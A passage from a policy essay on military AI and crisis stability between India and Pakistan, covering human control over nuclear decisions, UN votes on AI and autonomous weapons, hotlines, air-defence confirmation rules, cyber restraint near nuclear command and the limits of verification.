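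An army can combine all of these. India's network might fire under supervision at slow drones inside Indian airspace, but need an officer's approval for every shot at anything large enough to carry people and every shot that could land across the border.

### Control over the decision, and over the picture

Khan points out that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting machines decide on nuclear use. That is welcome, but much of the danger comes from the information leaders receive before they decide.

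Suppose an Indian prime minister receives a report that Pakistan is preparing missiles. One program has classified the vehicles in a drone image, a second has combined the image with radio intercepts, a third has ranked the report above 200 others, a fourth has summarised it, and a fifth has listed possible responses. If each program is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 77 per cent. The prime minister would have full control over the decision while having very little over the information behind it. Messmer warns that people may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a machine's error, and a leader at the end of this chain would have less of both than the analysts at the start.

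Official pledges on human control differ in how much they cover. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". A government could let software choose every report its leader reads and still keep the American and Chinese promise. That would be much harder to reconcile with the French and British promise, which also covers "informing" the decision.

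Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The 2024 statement therefore remains the clearer text on nuclear use, though it does not cover targeting software or air defence.

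Messmer suggests extending the 2024 pledge to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, having leaders make the promise separately. Neither India nor Pakistan shows any sign of planning to automate a launch, so the promise would require almost no sacrifice from them and change little about how they fight. Its main use would be to keep each from wrongly believing that the other had automated its launch. If Indian planners came to think that Pakistan had an automatic retaliation system, for example, they might plan to disable it first.

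### Votes and positions

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. In the preamble, it warned of "induced distortions in decision-making environments".

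The resolution is not binding. India, Pakistan and China abstained, and the other six nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to RSIS. A vote against did not mean a government wanted machines in charge. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored the benefits of AI in nuclear command, and Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

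Pakistan complained that the resolution covered nuclear command but not other dangers from AI. This is a fair criticism, since most of the reasons for worry in South Asia involve conventional forces. But Pakistan also objected that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them, which suggests that it did not want to disclose much itself. RSIS adds that governments have not yet defined human control or decided what counts as oversight. The Indian think tank ORF, in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

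| UN resolution | For–against–abstaining | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 (committee) | 163–5–5 | For | For |
| Regional conventional arms control, 2025 (committee) | 171–1–3 | Against | For |
| Regional conventional arms control, 2026 (committee) | 180–2–0 | Against | For |

The 2025 committee votes come from the United Nations record. India and Pakistan could both support the resolution on military AI because it required so little of them. Its main practical result was a round of informal exchanges in Geneva, according to a United Nations summary.

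India and Pakistan disagree more about autonomous weapons. Khan describes Pakistan as one of the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits, while India prefers flexible, voluntary norms within existing humanitarian law. India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the First Committee voting record compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (2025). Pakistan, but not India, endorsed the closing documents of the first two summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

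Support for some kind of rule is broad. In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed a text on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states had supported that year's UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But in November countries at talks in Geneva agreed only to continue talking. Opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia made it unclear whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Geneva talks will not soon produce a treaty that India and Pakistan could adopt.

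UN votes on regional arms control are a better guide to relations between India and Pakistan than the votes on AI. Pakistan sponsors the regional arms control resolution every year. India alone opposed it in 2025, and only Israel joined India in voting against it in 2026, when India cited cross-border security concerns, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Yet in 2025 India let Pakistan's resolution on regional confidence-building measures pass by consensus, as Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions* reported. India seems more willing to discuss communication between the two sides than to accept limits on its weapons. One likely reason is that any limit agreed with Pakistan would also constrain India in relation to China, without constraining China.

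### How the existing measures did in May 2025

The two armies' operations chiefs used their hotline much more in May 2025 than in several earlier crises, and they agreed the ceasefire over it. But as Wheeler and colleagues note, the fighting escalated quickly while the line was in use. On the last morning, the conversation took place four hours after Pakistan first tried to call. The officers can resolve incidents such as a patrol straying across the Line of Control, but they lack the political authority to start a ceasefire themselves or to decide whether a prime minister will leave an attack on an air base unanswered.

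A separate agreement, in force since 1991, forbids India and Pakistan to attack each other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material, and requires the two governments to exchange lists of these sites every January. There is no public evidence that either side attacked a listed site in May 2025, and India was careful to deny hitting Kirana Hills. This is a modest success, because neither side had much to gain from bombing a reactor. The strike that alarmed Pakistan was on the Nur Khan air base, and the agreement does not protect air bases or military headquarters.

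The third measure, agreed in 2005, requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests so that a peacetime test is not mistaken for an attack. It does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India fired by accident in 2022. The agreement did not help once the fighting began, because states do not announce their attacks in advance.

### A telephone line for drones

Khan proposes a dedicated channel for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for establishing whose drone was involved. After an exchange of fire, each side would quickly tell the other what its systems had engaged, what had deceived them and what they had misidentified. This would directly address the problem that a rival cannot tell whether a system malfunctioned or followed orders.

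A hotline would work best for a single stray drone on a quiet night. A large raid would soon overwhelm it. If officers needed five minutes to discuss each drone, 300 drones would take 25 hours. They would have to reserve the line for exceptions, such as an armed drone that had lost contact with its operator and was heading for a city.

A government could also use the channel to lie, blaming software for an attack it had ordered. But if an officer reports a drone's type, launch site and planned route before the other side recovers the wreckage, the wreckage may later disprove a false report. That gives an honest report some credibility, especially if earlier reports have proved accurate.

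South Asian Voices favours a similar clarification mechanism through the existing hotlines, which would be quicker to arrange than a separate line. However, junior officers could staff a separate line around the clock, so nobody would have to wait for a general to become available. Participants in the BASIC dialogues also suggested that the air forces and navies should have their own channels, because the fighting has moved from the ground to drones and missiles.

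### A pause for the gunners

Under Khan's "pause-and-verify" rule, an automated air-defence system would need a second confirmation before it widened its range of targets during an ambiguous alert. Suppose a battery has been firing at small drones for an hour, and its software starts to classify larger, faster objects as hostile. Somebody outside the battery would have to agree before it fired at those objects.

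The delay matters much more against faster targets. In 30 seconds, a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers a little over one kilometre, while a missile flying at nearly three times the speed of sound covers nearly 30. A rule that imposed the same pause on both would be useless or deadly against the missile. Exempting fast missiles would avoid this problem but would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot's software had classified it as a missile.

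Even against slower targets, the pause can prevent some losses and cause others. Over one night, it might save a friendly helicopter with six people aboard but let through four drones that the battery would otherwise have destroyed. That is a good result for the army if the drones carry cameras, but a bad one if they carry explosives and hit a crowded barracks. Crews will not know in advance what the drones carry, so the rule should probably be stricter near airports and friendly bases and looser around the targets an enemy most wants to hit.

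The second opinion also has to come from a source other than the merged radar picture the crew already sees. An air traffic controller who knows which aircraft are due to land would be a good choice, as the loss of the Indian helicopter at Srinagar showed.

Either country could adopt this rule without waiting for the other, and would benefit by losing fewer of its own aircraft. Either could also act alone on two other suggestions from South Asian Voices: requiring operators to check several sources before a strike, particularly when the target might have a nuclear role, and regularly auditing and cleaning old targeting data. Some sites in the old records behind India's electronic-intelligence application may since have changed hands or purpose. An army could require a recent image of any old location before it appears on a commander's screen.

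### Protecting nuclear command

Khan also proposes an informal understanding that neither side will use cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command. Wheeler and colleagues want a formal agreement that covers nuclear installations as well. Either measure would address a fear that grows quickly in a crisis. A Pakistani leader whose screens go blank during an Indian air raid may suspect that India is trying to cut him off from his nuclear forces before destroying them.

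India and Pakistan would find it hard to decide which military networks to leave alone. An air-force network that carries orders to fighter squadrons may also carry messages to nuclear units, and Pakistan is unlikely to tell India which cables matter most. Neither country will stop trying to read the other's plans, and an intruder copying messages looks much like one preparing to delete them. A realistic promise would therefore forbid disrupting networks without mentioning espionage. Nobody could verify it, but it might still restrain each country's own planners, who would need a minister's permission to prepare an attack that the government had publicly renounced.

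Wheeler and colleagues also propose adding new facilities to the agreement on nuclear installations. Adding reactors would be straightforward, but listing warhead depots would reveal potential targets, and Pakistan relies on concealment. Protecting air bases with a nuclear role would allow Pakistan to fly conventional raids from runways that India had promised not to attack.

Requiring notice of more types of weapons test would be easier. Wheeler and colleagues would add cruise missiles, hypersonic missiles and drone swarms to the existing agreement. Each side's radars can often detect a test, so a country that cheated might be caught. The main problem is deciding how many drones count as a swarm. With a threshold of ten, armies would be sending notices every day, but with a threshold of 500 they may never send one. The benefit would also be small, because no India–Pakistan crisis since 1998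 has begun with a test that the other side mistook for an attack.

### What an inspector cannot see

Satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can count launchers, but an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval. The difference may be one software setting, which a technician could change in minutes once the inspector had left. An inspector who read the code could learn more, but would also learn how to fool the drone. South Asian Voices concludes that military secrecy rules out external technical audits.

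Agreements are more likely to work when they cover behaviour that the other side can observe. A 1991 agreement already requires each country to keep its combat aircraft ten kilometres away from the other's airspace, and a similar rule for armed drones would let radar operators on both sides see most violations. Each government can also tell whether the other answers the hotline and gives notice before a test, but not how long an enemy officer looked at a target before approving it.

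India and Pakistan would doubt each other's motives even over measures that both could verify. Pakistan may sincerely believe that autonomous weapons are destabilising, but binding limits would also suit it because it has less money to spend on them. India prefers voluntary norms, which suit a country that expects to lead in the technology. Each can, with some justification, dismiss the other's position as self-interested.

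An arms agreement rarely restricts both sides equally. If India and Pakistan both kept their nuclear forces at low readiness and changed nothing else, India would keep its advantage in conventional weapons. A ban on cheap armed drones would deprive Pakistan of one of its more affordable ways to strike back. A rule against attacking bases with a nuclear role would restrict India more, because it is better able to hit them. Measures to prevent accidents avoid most of this imbalance, since neither government gains when an air-defence battery mistakenly shoots down an airliner.

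### Whether politics matters more

People started all six crises since 1998 on purpose, but many of these proposals assume that the danger comes from mistakes. Requiring a second confirmation in an air-defence battery would not have stopped India from striking on 7 May 2025. On this view, the two countries should worry less about rules for software than about militant attacks, Kashmir and whether their leaders can talk to each other.

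Wheeler and colleagues focus mostly on politics. They recommend direct lines between the two leaders and between their national security advisers, and want the governments to fully establish a foreign secretaries' hotline that dates from 2004. They also call on India to restore the Indus Waters Treaty and on both countries to revive a 1950 press code against warmongering.

A new hotline is useful only if someone is willing to speak on it. On the evening of 27 February 2019, after Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Pakistan's envoy in Delhi passed on a message that Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to talk to Narendra Modi. According to the Indian diplomat Ajay Bisaria, Modi's office replied that he was not available at that hour and that any urgent message could go through Bisaria. Modi may have had good reasons to refuse, since taking the call could have looked weak or given Pakistan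 a way to delay. A leaders' hotline would have delivered the request faster, but Modi might still have refused.

Contact does not always calm a crisis. In one of BASIC's simulations, the officers spoke in every round and the crisis still got worse. Wheeler and colleagues therefore want each side to use the call to explain why it considers its own action defensive, acknowledge that the action may look different from across the border, and ask how the other side sees it. They suggest that officials learn a checklist of these steps before a crisis, because few people would think of them during a missile attack.

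The political view is persuasive about how crises begin, but less so about what happens once fighting starts. Before a prime minister can call to say that a drone attack was a mistake, he has to know that it was, and his staff may need an hour to find out. If the drone channel gave him the facts in ten minutes, he could call before the other side had chosen its targets.
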